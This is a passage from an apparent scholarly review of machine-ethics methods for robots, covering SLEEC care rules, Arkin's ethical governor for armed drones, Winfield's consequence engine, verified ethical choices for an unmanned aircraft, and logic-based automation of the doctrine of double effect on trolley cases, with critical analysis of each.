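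For dressing, the user gives each type of garment a score. In the example, a shirt or blouse scores 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a dress 1 and jewellery 0, and she counts as dressed if the total is 0.8 or more. A blouse and a skirt total 0.9, which is enough, but a blouse alone is not. This is a sensible way to let someone set her own standard of modesty, though few people would want to enter all the scores.

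Distress is more complicated. The robot takes the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature and compares them with a table of fuzzy rules. Each rule *i* assigns a level of distress Dᵢ, which is 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium or 0.8 for high. Its weight wᵢ is the degree to which the worst-fitting of the four measurements matches the rule. The overall score is the weighted average

D* = Σ Dᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ

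and above 0.6 the user counts as highly distressed. In the worked example the score is 0.635, so the robot would open the curtains even if she were undressed.

The cut-off is arbitrary. Suppose only two rules apply, one for medium distress with weight 0.55 and one for high distress with weight 0.45. The score is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.635, so the robot treats her as highly distressed and exposes her to the street, even though "medium" describes her better than "high". The measurements are also poor evidence of distress about curtains, since flu raises temperature and heart rate too. Assadi and Inverardi did not test the method on a robot or ask anyone whether its scores matched how they felt.

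### Who decides, and when is the set complete?

The published sets of SLEEC rules come mostly from researchers, although the rules are supposed to come from a broad group. For the study by Feng and colleagues, two technical and two non-technical co-authors wrote ALMI's 39 rules. None of the eight people who wrote rules for that study took part as a patient or care-home resident.

De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academics to review their rules, choosing them partly because they were easy to reach. All four worked in areas related to computer science and had published on SLEEC methods. The interviewees improved the rules, for instance by adding one for patients who complain of being tired. But they included no patients or nurses, who would surely have had opinions about the rule that has the robot gently wake a sleeping patient for a meal and alert a nurse if he is not awake within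 five minutes.

The experts interviewed also disagreed about another rule, which forbids the robot to share a patient's data without his consent. Two of them thought the consent exception protected the patient's autonomy, while a third saw it as a legal requirement. The researchers sided with the third. Their choice changed only the exception's label and not the robot's behaviour, but the procedure provides no way to decide whose view should prevail when a disagreement does affect behaviour.

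In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) write human values as goals alongside the system's technical goals, then derive SLEEC rules from them, so that people can negotiate such disputes during design. They applied this to a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. A program can detect that two goals conflict, but people still have to decide which one gives way. Calinescu and colleagues say this requires better methods of deliberation, and accept that persistent disagreement may be a reason to cancel a robot.

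Some decisions could also wait until the robot is in someone's home. De Sanctis and colleagues suggest adapting the rules to individual users, or letting the user and the robot negotiate what it should do. The woman on the kitchen floor could have decided beforehand, while she was well, how long the robot must respect a refusal. This seems fairer than a limit that strangers set so that it wouldn't conflict with a smoke alarm.

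It is also unclear when to stop adding rules. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) treats complete requirements as a precondition for verification, but notes that it is very hard to write requirements that capture what people find obviously reasonable in a situation. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's 1950 remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and call for formal criteria for when a set is sufficient. For now, a team usually stops when another round of discussion raises no new concerns, so the resulting rules, like a list of hazards, depend on who takes part.

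LEGOS-SLEEC depends on its users to think of the relevant situations. It can prove that R3 prevents a call for an unconscious person only if they have specified that the robot must be able to make one. Otherwise, it has nothing to compare the rules with. SLEEC@run.time relies even more directly on the rules being complete, because it classifies a situation in which no rule applies as ethically acceptable. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that this classification is valid only if the rule set is complete.

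Suppose the woman on the floor refuses an ambulance but asks the robot to ring her daughter. R1, R2 and R3′ do not cover that request, so the robot would obey all three whether it made the call or went back to fetching the pasta.

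## Ethical governors that check an action before the robot takes it

One way to apply ethical rules in a robot's software is through an ethical governor, a component that checks the robot's proposed actions against ethical criteria before the robot carries them out. Dennis calls such designs constraint-based in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*. These designs are based on the assumption that not all of a robot's reasoning involves ethics, so a sub-system can handle the ethics and limit the rest. SLEEC@run.time, whose duties override the robot's existing plan, is closely related.

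A safety stop also acts just before the motors do, but it responds to a physical quantity such as distance or force and can only halt the machine. It would keep a care robot from bumping into a patient but not from reading out her diagnosis in front of a visitor.

A governor also differs from a planner with built-in norms, such as Jackson's, which never produces a forbidden plan. A governor checks proposals from a planner that may contain no norms. It is therefore easier to add to an existing robot, but it can only check an action after the planner has proposed it. Like DIARC's older Goal Manager, a governor that examines one action at a time may let the robot carry out the first steps of a plan before it reaches a forbidden one.

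### Arkin's governor for armed robots

The best-known early governor was for military robots. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) described it in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* and named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe bounds. The robot's governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out.

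The governor applies *constraints*, which are prohibitions or obligations. Each constraint has a logical form for the program and a description in plain words for the operator. For example, the ban on attacking cultural property has the logical form `TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark`. Constraints from the laws of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires two-key permission. The rules of engagement for a particular mission go into short-term memory.

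When the robot proposes an attack, the governor makes its checks in this order:

1. The robot must have authority to use lethal force, there must be a military need, and someone must have accepted responsibility.
2. The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty.
3. No prohibition may apply.
4. At least one obligation must require the attack.
5. There must be a weapon and a release position that keep the expected harm to bystanders and buildings within a limit.

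If any check fails, the robot does not fire. Under the fourth check, the absence of a prohibition, which logicians call weak permission, is not enough to allow an attack.

For the fifth check, the program starts with the most effective weapon. It tries different release positions, discards those that break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least "carnage". It then checks the collateral damage against a table that allows more damage for more important targets, from none for the least important to a high level for the most important. If the damage is too great, the program tries a less effective weapon.

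Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone whose controller they had set to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers are attending a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor suppresses the attack because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. This prohibition would not have protected the soldiers if the funeral had been far from any landmark.

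In the other scenario, an enemy convoy is close to a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The rules of engagement require an attack, and no prohibition rules it out altogether. The governor finds a release position for a 500-pound bomb that spares the hospital and the flats but may kill the people in the taxi.

Arkin and colleagues write that the governor minimises casualties, but their algorithm stops at the first weapon whose expected carnage is acceptable. The drone was also carrying Hellfire missiles. In the demonstration's hypothetical figures, a missile endangers non-combatants within 20 feet and has a 20% chance of neutralising a small convoy, while the bomb endangers them within 2,000 feet and has a 90% chance. Since the bomb passed, the program would never have tried the missile. That choice may be defensible, but it puts military effect ahead of the lives in the taxi, and a reader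 could easily miss this in the code.

The second check depends on the robot identifying targets accurately despite the fog of war, which Arkin and colleagues call a major assumption. In the simulations, the soldiers at the funeral were already labelled as enemies. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that in many wars fighters wear no uniform and even humans find the distinction extremely hard. A governor that applies the laws of war correctly could still permit an attack on a farmer if it mistakes him for a fighter. Arkin told the journalist Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US Department of Defense would ever use the design.

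He later adapted the idea to health care. Dennis and Fisher describe a version that monitors conversations between a caregiver and a patient with Parkinson's disease. Patients often lose control of their facial muscles, so a caregiver may miss what they are feeling. The governor picks up cues such as raised voices, and the robot responds with a remark or a gesture. This governor checks people's behaviour and has to start an action, whereas the military one only suppresses or modifies the robot's actions.

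### A robot that simulates the consequences

Preventing harm often requires a robot to abandon its task, and its ordinary planner may never generate that option. Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory therefore gave the robot a component called a consequence engine, which compares many possible actions, whether or not they serve the robot's goal.

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, explain the engine with an example in which a robot and a human are both heading for a hole in the ground. The engine simulates each of the robot's possible next actions, including what the human will do meanwhile. It then scores the outcome for both the robot and the human from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with 4 for a low-speed collision.

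| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for human | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe; human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe; human falls in |

The engine then applies a rule. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action with the least bad outcome for the human. In this case the robot moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the human, which an ordinary safety system would prevent.

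In the experiments, the robot was an e-puck, a small wheeled machine, and other e-pucks stood in for humans. The hole was a virtual square, 60 centimetres across, which the stand-ins could not detect. Every half second, a laptop simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible moves. The scoring was more elaborate than in the table, favouring moves towards the robot's goal and, when the simulation predicted danger for a stand-in, moves towards that stand-in. The robot rescued a stand-in by driving into its path, so that the stand-in's own collision avoidance turned it away from the hole.

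On its own, the robot avoided the hole every time. With one stand-in present, the robot rescued it in every run, though Winfield and colleagues do not say how many runs there were. They then ran the experiment 33 times with two stand-ins heading towards the hole at once. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) reports that the robot saved one of them in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14, so it saved at least one in 58% of runs.

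The 14 failures are surprising, because the robot had time to save one of the two stand-ins. Videos showed that it would set off towards one, turn towards the other, and reach neither in time. It changed direction because the engine starts afresh every half second and keeps no record of its last choice. Restarting had helped in the simpler trial, where each new simulation corrected the errors of the previous one.

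Winfield and colleagues chose not to add a rule for choosing between the two because they thought it should come from ethics, not engineering. That is reasonable for deciding whom to save. But a rule that the robot should pick either one and stick to its choice needs very little ethics, since almost any moral view would prefer one rescue to none.

The trials also make the robot's task easier in one respect, because the stand-ins are programmed to swerve, whereas a person might step over an e-puck and into the hole. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* quotes the suitably modest claim that such a machine can attend to one kind of moral consideration, not that it can choose the right action all things considered.

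### Checking the engine's choices

A series of 33 runs leaves most situations untested, so Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the consequence engine as an agent that a model checker could examine. Their version keeps only the actions that are best for humans, then narrows those to the ones that are best for the robot. The robot takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal.

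Since a model checker needs a finite number of states, Dennis and colleagues represented the arena as a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step the robot can move to any square, and each of two humans has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The model checker proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that the humans stay out of the hole, because sometimes the hole lies between the robot and the human. It did prove a weaker result for each human. If the robot always has a safe path to that human when it believes she is in danger, she does not fall in, or, strictly, the robot never believes that she has fallen in.

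The grid did not reproduce the dilemma from the arena. Whenever both humans moved towards the hole together, the robot was already in a corner from which it could not reach one of them, so it had no choice to make. Bremner and colleagues later noted that the model's probabilities were very different from the experimental results. The proof was sound for the grid, but engineers could learn little from it about the e-pucks.

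### What was proved about the unmanned aircraft

The most precise result of this kind concerns a hypothetical unmanned aircraft. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues introduced the example in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* and developed it in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016). Ordinary software makes the decisions in normal flight, and the researchers assume its designers have already made it ethical. In an emergency, a planner proposes new plans and labels each one with the ethical principles it would violate. A BDI agent then chooses between them.

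In one scenario the aircraft has to make an emergency landing. The policy contains four principles, in order of importance: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage yourself, do not damage property. The agent compares two plans, P and Q, as follows:

1. If P violates a principle and Q violates none, P is worse.
2. If both violate principles, the agent ignores the violations they share. P is worse if its most serious remaining violation is graver than Q's.
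3. If those are equally grave, P is worse if it violates more principles.

In another scenario, the aircraft turns left and damages itself and some airport equipment, rather than turn right and perhaps hit people or carry straight on and perhaps hit a manned aircraft.

The researchers used a model checker to test every combination of violations the plans could have. They found that the agent never knowingly selects an unethical plan when it has an ethical one, and that when every plan is unethical, it selects one that is no worse than any other by the three rules above.

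They also checked fixed scenarios. In the emergency landing, the planner can offer an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The researchers varied which of these were available and confirmed that the aircraft lands on the road only if there is no empty field. When they also varied whether attempted plans succeeded, the agent still always chose the least unethical option.

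The word "knowingly" is important because the agent has no information beyond the labels. If the planner fails to detect some people in the long grass, the agent treats the field as empty. The proof also doesn't show that the planner generates every possible plan. If it never generates a plan to land in the empty field, the aircraft may land on the road and still satisfy the property.

The ranking is also open to dispute. It compares the most serious violations first and uses the number of violations only to break ties, so the aircraft would wreck itself and cut off a town's electricity rather than injure one sheep. The labels do not include probabilities either, so a slight risk to a person and a near-certain death would count the same. A model checker can confirm that the agent follows this policy, but not whether the policy is desirable.

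### A robot that logs its reasons

The aircraft existed only in software. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Winfield and Vanderelst based the consequence engine on simulation instead of verified logic. Bremner and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2019. Their robot simulates the outcomes of its possible tasks, and a BDI agent compares the results using Asimov's laws.

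The experiment used two Naos, small humanoid robots, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres that contained a "dangerous" object and a safe one. One Nao stood in for a human. If the simulation showed this Nao approaching the danger, the ethical robot's planner added three points at which the robot could block its path. The agent compared all the options, first by how close the human would get to danger, then by how well the robot would obey any order, and then by the danger to the robot.

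| Situation | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|
| Its own goal was the dangerous object | Went to the safe object instead |
| The human ordered it to the dangerous object | Obeyed |
| The human walked towards the dangerous object | Blocked the way, then went to its own goal |
| The same, but the human had also ordered the robot there | Blocked the way, then obeyed |
| The human walked towards danger, and the robot had an extra rule in favour of arriving early | Waited directly in the human's path |

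Without the extra rule, the robot arrived from the side because its predictions of walking times were slightly wrong. With the rule, it had time to spare and intercepted more cleanly, but closer to the danger. Bremner and colleagues describe only one representative trial of each experiment, so they give no success rate to compare with the e-pucks'. The stand-in walked at only about two centimetres a second and the robot at about four, while the ethical layer updated its choice about once a second. A real person could have crossed the arena before the layer had updated more than a few times.

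An "ethical black box" recorded the robot's beliefs, the rule it applied and the result of each comparison. An investigator can use this log to find out, for example, that the robot disobeyed an order because every task that satisfied it would have left the human too close to danger.

The researchers also verified the agent against each of the three laws. The property for the first law says roughly that the agent never chooses a task if another would be better for the human:

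□(B(current(t₁)) → ¬(t₂ ≺ t₁))

Here □ means "always", B(current(t₁)) means the agent believes t₁ is its current task, and t₂ ≺ t₁ means t₂ keeps the human further from danger. If both tasks keep her far enough away, neither counts as better. With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states and each property took less than a minute to check. With three tasks, the researchers stopped the program after a week. They then excluded impossible cases, such as t₁ being better than t₂, t₂ better than t₃ and t₃ better than t₁. This left about 1.7 million states, and each check took between 64 and 77 hours.

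Three tasks are still fewer than the five the robot compared in the rescue experiments, two from its ordinary controller and three from the planner. Bremner and colleagues considered the three-task case sufficient because the planner adds three. They may well be right, since the agent compares tasks in pairs, but the model checker did not establish that three tasks are enough.

The model checker also examined a translation of the robot's Python code, not the code itself. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends writing the agent in the language Gwendolen, so that the same model checker can examine the program the robot will run. This checking happens before the robot is in use, so it does not slow the robot down.

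Other recent work changes what a governor measures. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) combines a continuous estimate of ethical risk with a logical check of the rules, for robots that handle objects. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) objects that governors and consequence engines judge single actions or short plans, and proposes keeping a running total of a robot's deviations from acceptable behaviour. This is a real gap, since a governor that checked each of Ari's prompts separately would pass them all, even though Menon and colleagues feared an "erosion of confidence" from the repetition.

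### The house that would not evacuate

Designers might ask the people affected by a robot to approve its values in advance, hoping to avoid disputes about policy. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, use a mistake from their own work to argue that verification is still needed, even if the software applies those values faithfully.

They had programmed a smart home to follow the doctrine of double effect. This principle can permit an action with a harmful side effect if nobody intends the harm, the harm is not a means to the good, and the good sufficiently outweighs it. The designers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, to represent the electricity used. They expected the house to switch on the lights and evacuate everyone if there was a fire at night. It did not evacuate them, for the following reason:

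1. People can leave the house only if they can see.
2. At night they can see only if the lights are on.
3. Having the lights on is therefore a means to getting people to safety.
4. Having the lights on has a negative value, and the doctrine forbids using something bad as a means to something good.

The total value of the evacuation is +9, but the total makes no difference once another condition fails. Everyone involved might have approved each of these values and the doctrine without noticing this result. The designers of an earlier version could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further effect of the lights being on. The lights would then have no negative value, and the electricity used would be a side effect of the evacuation rather than a means to it. This works, but it makes the occupants' lives depend on where the model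 assigns the −1.

Dennis and Fisher conclude that engineers should specify two kinds of property. One concerns whether the program implements its ethical theory correctly, for instance by always choosing the option the theory ranks least bad. The other concerns whether the theory and values are the right ones, which engineers can test with scenarios where the correct action is clear. The test "If there is a fire, evacuate, whether it is day or night" exposes the fault in the smart home. The aircraft's landing on the road was another such test.

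Nobody can specify the right answer to every dilemma, but scenario tests need agreement only about the cases they cover. Like the SLEEC tools, though, they depend on someone thinking of the scenario. Specifications can also contain errors. In Bremner and colleagues' paper, two of the three formulas for Asimov's laws do not match the explanations that follow them. The printed formula for the first law has the two tasks the wrong way round.

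### Correct reasoning from false beliefs

All these proofs concern what an agent does *given its beliefs*, so an aircraft that lands on people it has not detected still satisfies every property the researchers verified. Critics can fairly question how much such proofs do to protect people.

Bremner and colleagues claim to verify only the reasons for a choice. The model checker gives the agent every combination of beliefs, whether true or false, and confirms that the agent chooses properly in each case. Engineers can test the cameras and motors by other methods. If a proof depends on an assumption about the world, a monitor can check that assumption while the robot runs and react if the assumption is false.

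This is a good defence of the division of labour. The division also helps after an accident, because investigators who know that the agent's choices were correct can concentrate on its beliefs. But a monitor that relies on the same cameras will also miss the people in the long grass. For a robot that works among people, perception errors probably cause harm more often than errors in comparing three tasks, and the proofs do not cover perception errors.

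### Whether to build such robots at all

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins have argued that the reasons researchers usually give for building moral machines do not justify building them. Dennis and Fisher give one such reason in their 2024 paper, which is that machines increasingly work in changing and uncertain surroundings, so designers cannot determine in advance whether each action will be ethical and the machine has to judge this at the time.

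That reply assumes that the robot will be in those surroundings. A manufacturer could keep it out of them or give it fewer abilities. A kitchen robot without a telephone would never have to decide whether to override a woman's refusal of an ambulance, but it also couldn't call one when she wanted it. The case for an explicit governor is therefore only as strong as the case for giving the robot the ability that needs governing.

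The question is more pressing for weapons. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* describes Arkin's governor as meant to make war robots act more ethically than human soldiers, who may lose their inhibitions under the stress of combat. It also raises the question of whether using AI to abolish war would be better than developing "ethical" robot soldiers. Few armies face that choice, but a governor could make an armed robot look more acceptable than its ability to identify targets warrants.

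Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) raise a different worry in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*. They argue that building ethical robots necessarily makes it easier to build unethical ones, and report three experiments in support. Their worry carries some weight because Winfield had built ethical robots himself. The consequence engine shows why their argument is plausible. To protect the human, the engine has to work out which of the robot's actions would leave her worst off, so changing "least unsafe" to "most unsafe" in its rule would make the robot let her fall into the hole.

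People can build a crudely harmful robot without an ethical governor, but a ready-made prediction of what will hurt someone would save them a good deal of work. Arkin and colleagues protect the governor from tampering by requiring two keys to change the laws of war in the robot's memory. That may stop a hacker or a single rogue operator, but not an owner who holds both keys. A proof completed before delivery also does not cover a rule that someone edits afterwards.

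## Proving that an action is permissible

Arkin's governor allows an attack only if some obligation requires it. In 2005, Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello proposed a similarly strict standard for everything a robot does, under which the robot should act only if a program can prove, in a logic that people have chosen, that the action is permissible.

### The proposal and its demonstration

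Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, set out the full method. People choose a code of ethics, which may mix theories. For example, a hospital might weigh costs and benefits when setting doses of painkillers but follow fixed principles about mercy killing. Logicians then translate the code into a deontic logic and add formulas about the world, from general truths about time to the hospital's floor plan. Programmers implement the logic's rules of proof. The robots should take only permissible actions, and every obligatory one except when actions tie or conflict. If the program cannot settle a case, the robot suspends its behaviour while people work on the question with interactive proof software.

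In the slides for a talk, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, Bringsjord (2006) called logic "our only hope" and said people would have to help because machines are "such dim reasoners". The paper is milder and concedes that another approach might work.

The demonstration uses the intensive-care example that Furbach and colleagues later ran on their Hyper prover. If robot R1 ended its patient's life support, her organs could save five other people. If robot R2 delayed the pain medication, the hospital would save money. The logic, which John Horty devised, has one operator for what an agent sees to and another for what it ought to see to. The researchers asked whether the best outcome, in which neither robot does harm, follows from each of four codes.

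| Code | R1 and the life support | R2 and the medication | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | Ought to end it | No instruction | No |
| O | No instruction | Ought not to delay it | No |
| J* | Ought to end it | Ought to delay it | No |
| O* | Ought not to end it | Ought not to delay it | Yes |

The proof also needs the assumption that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to something, then it sees to that thing. This supplies the step from "ought to happen" to "happens" that Hyper's proof lacked. But it assumes that the robots obey, which is what engineers have to bring about.

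The demonstration also does less than the proposal describes. It compares whole codes before anyone installs them, and no robot searches for a proof before it acts. The proof also could not have helped people who disagreed about which outcome was best.

### Why "knows" cannot be an ordinary predicate

Horty's logic covers what agents do and ought to do, but not what they know or intend, so it is too weak for the doctrine of double effect, which depends on the agent's intentions. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) uses a richer language, the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC).

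It is based on the event calculus, which uses first-order logic to describe how events change the world. First-order logic is the standard logic of objects, their properties, and the words "all" and "some". A *fluent* is a fact that can change, such as `dead(P1)`. Events initiate and terminate fluents, and a fluent that is true stays true until an event terminates it.

DCEC adds operators for agents' mental states. K(a, t, φ) means that agent *a* knows at time *t* that φ is true. The operators B, D and I work the same way for belief, desire and intention. The obligation operator is dyadic. O(a, t, φ, χ) means that in situation φ, *a* ought to bring about χ. Operators can nest, so a robot can represent that a nurse believes that Ada knows something.

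Rules of inference give the operators their meaning. For instance, if an agent knows something, then it is true and the agent believes it. Under another rule, an agent intends to do its duty if it believes it is in a certain situation and correctly believes that it has that duty there. This rule assumes an agent more conscientious than most people.

Treating "knows" as an ordinary predicate, like "is taller than", leads to a contradiction, although it would be simpler. Suppose a detective knows that whoever owns the knife is the killer, but does not know that Moe, who owns the knife, is the killer.

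1. K(a, Killer(owner(knife))). She knows that the knife's owner is the killer.
2. ¬K(a, Killer(Moe)). She does not know that Moe is the killer.
3. Moe = owner(knife).
4. K(a, Killer(Moe)), from lines 1 and 3.
5. Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other.

First-order logic allows line 4 because it lets a program replace one name for a thing with another. This is harmless for most predicates: if the knife's owner is tall, so is Moe. It fails for knowledge, because the detective may not know that Moe is the knife's owner. A care robot could make the same mistake about a nurse who knows that the patient in bed 4 is allergic to penicillin but not that Ada is now in bed 4. The robot would wrongly conclude that the nurse knows Ada is allergic, and might not warn her.

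### How ShadowProver avoids the contradiction

One way to avoid the contradiction is to write out the entire proof system of the richer logic inside first-order logic. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call this accurate but "excruciatingly slow". Their own program, ShadowProver, alternates between first-order proof and rules for the operators. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, give the steps:

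1. Replace each formula that begins with an operator such as K or B by a plain symbol, its "shadow".
2. Pass the result to an ordinary first-order prover. If it finds a proof, stop.
3. Otherwise, go back to the original formulas and apply the rules for the operators to derive new ones. Reason inside each agent's beliefs in the same way.
4. If this adds nothing new, report failure. If it adds something, return to step 1.

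In the knife example, line 1 becomes a symbol X and line 2 becomes ¬Y. The first-order prover treats X as a single unit, so it cannot replace "owner of the knife" with "Moe" inside it and finds no contradiction. The program then applies the rule that whatever an agent knows is true, which adds the formula Killer(owner(knife)). In the next round, the prover combines this formula with line 3 and derives Killer(Moe), but it does not derive that the detective knows Moe is the killer.

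*Learning Ex Nihilo* (2019) includes a theorem that every inference made with computable rules has a counterpart in first-order logic. This supports handing much of the work to a first-order prover, but it does not show that the search finds every proof. Govindarajulu and colleagues had not yet proved that their algorithm was sound (it proves only what follows from the premises) or complete (it can prove everything that follows). They also had no benchmarks, because no similar program existed for comparison.

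### Double effect on the trolley track

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the doctrine on two trolley cases. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people, P1 and P2, on track 1. In the switch case, the agent can divert the trolley onto track 2, where it will kill P3. In the push case, the agent can push P3 in front of the trolley, which will kill him and stop the trolley. In experiments, most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing P3.

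| Condition | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| F1: the action is not forbidden | Pass | Pass |
| F2: the good outweighs the bad by more than a threshold γ | Pass | Pass |
| F3a: the agent intends a good effect | Pass | Pass |
| F3b: the agent intends no bad effect | Pass | Pass |
| F4: no bad effect is a means to a good one | Pass | Fail |
| F5: the agent could not avoid the choice and would rather not face it | Left out | Left out |

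The printed formula for F1 has a negation sign too many. With Γ for everything the program takes as given, the intended condition is

Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t))

The formula means that the program cannot prove that the agent ought not to do α in situation σ. The printed version has ¬O where this one has O, so an action would count as permissible unless the program could prove that it was *not* forbidden. That test would allow plainly forbidden actions and reject plainly innocent ones.

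Even the corrected condition is weaker than the 2005 proposal, because it requires only weak permission rather than a proof that the action is permissible.

For F2, the program adds up utilities μ over every moment *y* from the action to a chosen horizon:

Σ_y [ Σ μ(f, y) for fluents the action initiates − Σ μ(f, y) for fluents it terminates ] > γ

A death has utility −1 and everything else has 0, so staying alive adds nothing to the sum. Lives saved seem to count instead as deaths that the action "terminates". P1 and P2 are not yet dead, so this makes sense only by comparison with what happens if the agent does nothing. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord do not explain this step, but they simulated each case with and without the action. On this reading, the sum at each moment is −1 for P3 minus −2 for P1 and P2, which equals +1 and exceeds the threshold of 0.5 in both cases.

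The threshold is low for a doctrine that requires benefits to outweigh harm "by a significant amount". With these utilities, any action that saves at least one more life than it takes will pass, even one that kills 999 people to save 1,000. A higher threshold would only partly solve this, because each extra moment adds to the sum, so a longer horizon makes F2 easier to satisfy. A longer horizon strengthens only the conditions on intentions and means, which then cover more moments, although Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that it gives a stronger version of the doctrine.

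F3a and F3b depend on what the agent intends. The program includes a duty to save P1 and P2, and the rule about conscientious agents implies that the agent intends to fulfill it. Nothing in the program implies an intention to kill P3, so F3b holds even when the agent pushes him.

### When is harm a means?

F4 separates the two cases, and its definition of "means" also needs repair. Let ⊙(f) be the set of things a fluent *f* mentions, so that ⊙(`dead(P3)`) contains only P3. Let ⊗(Γ, θ) be what remains of Γ after deleting every formula that mentions anything in the set θ. Then *f* at time t₁ is a means to *g* at a later time t₂ if

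- Γ proves that *f* holds at t₁ and *g* holds at t₂, and
- ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) proves that *g* does not hold at t₂.

Parallel definitions cover cases where the effect is that something does not happen, such as P1 not dying. The second line of the printed definition contains Γ − ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)), which keeps exactly the formulas it should delete. The definition also joins the two lines with "implies" instead of "and", so a harm that never occurred would count as a means to anything that came later.

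In the switch case, deleting P3 leaves the side track empty. The trolley still turns onto it, and P1 and P2 survive, so P3's death is only a side effect. In the push case, deleting P3 also deletes the push. The trolley rolls on and kills P1 and P2, so P3's death counts as a means and the action fails the test.

The program took 0.49 seconds to establish that F4 holds in the switch case and 0.055 seconds to establish that it fails in the push case. Checking F1, F3a and F3b took 0.57 seconds for both cases together. The simulations for F2 were slower, taking 0.591 seconds without the action and 1.116 seconds with it in the switch case. The full verdict for that case therefore took between two and three seconds.

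Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect" and note that it becomes less intuitive when the two effects share an object. This is a serious limitation for a care robot, because most treatment hurts and helps the same person. Suppose an injection causes Ada pain and later cures her. Deleting Ada also deletes the cure, so the pain counts as a means to the cure and the robot may not give the injection.

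The definition also goes wrong when either of two harms would have been enough to achieve the good outcome. Suppose a trolley is heading for five people and the robot can open a trapdoor above the track. If one heavy man is standing on the trapdoor, his death is a means to saving the five, so the robot may not open it. If two men are standing there, each heavy enough to stop the trolley, deleting either death leaves the other man to stop it, so neither death counts as a means. Saving five lives for two lost is well above the threshold, so the robot may open the trapdoor.

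F5 requires counterfactual reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different, and the researchers left it for future work. Without F5, the program compares the action only with doing nothing. If the trolley had working brakes, diverting it into P3 would still satisfy every condition the program checks.

In 2019 Govindarajulu and colleagues described an amended doctrine that allows self-sacrifice. F4 forbids a robot to stop the trolley with its own body, because the damage to the robot is a means to saving P1 and P2. The amended doctrine permits this if the robot knows that only it will be harmed. It might still forbid the road-repair robot to block a car to save a child, because the car's occupants could also be harmed. The new condition requires an agent to have beliefs about itself *as* itself, which the part of DCEC used in the 2019 algorithm could not yet express.

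### The same doctrine in logic programs

Other researchers had already automated double effect with logic programming, in which a program consists of rules and a solver finds the conclusions consistent with them. In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, Pereira and Saptawijaya applied this method to six trolley cases. Their program first rules out any action that involves intentional killing, then selects the remaining action that leaves the fewest people dead. When the footbridge held a heavy rock instead of a man, the program selected pushing the rock. Its verdicts matched those of most people in experiments.

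They also modelled the doctrine of *triple* effect, which the philosopher Frances Kamm proposed for cases such as the loop. In the loop case, the side track leads back to the five people, and the trolley will spare them only if it hits a heavy man on that track. Kamm distinguishes acting *in order to* cause harm from acting *because* harm will occur. Diverting the trolley creates a new threat to the five, and the agent can divert it because hitting the man will remove that threat. The program forbids diverting the trolley under double effect. Under triple effect, it allows diverting the trolley if the man is already on the loop, but still forbids pushing him onto an empty one.

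Govindarajulu and Bringsjord later wrote that their formalisation covers triple effect and that they had produced the first computer simulations of it, but Pereira and Saptawijaya had already simulated it. The 2017 simulations also cover only the switch and push cases, on which double and triple effect agree. In the loop case, removing the man would let the trolley return and kill the others, so F4 would forbid what triple effect allows.

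Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, object that Pereira and Saptawijaya's program does not work out whether a killing is intentional. The programmer labels each ending `i_kill` (intentional) or `ni_kill` (not intentional), and so does most of the moral reasoning before the program runs. Every new case also needs its own program.

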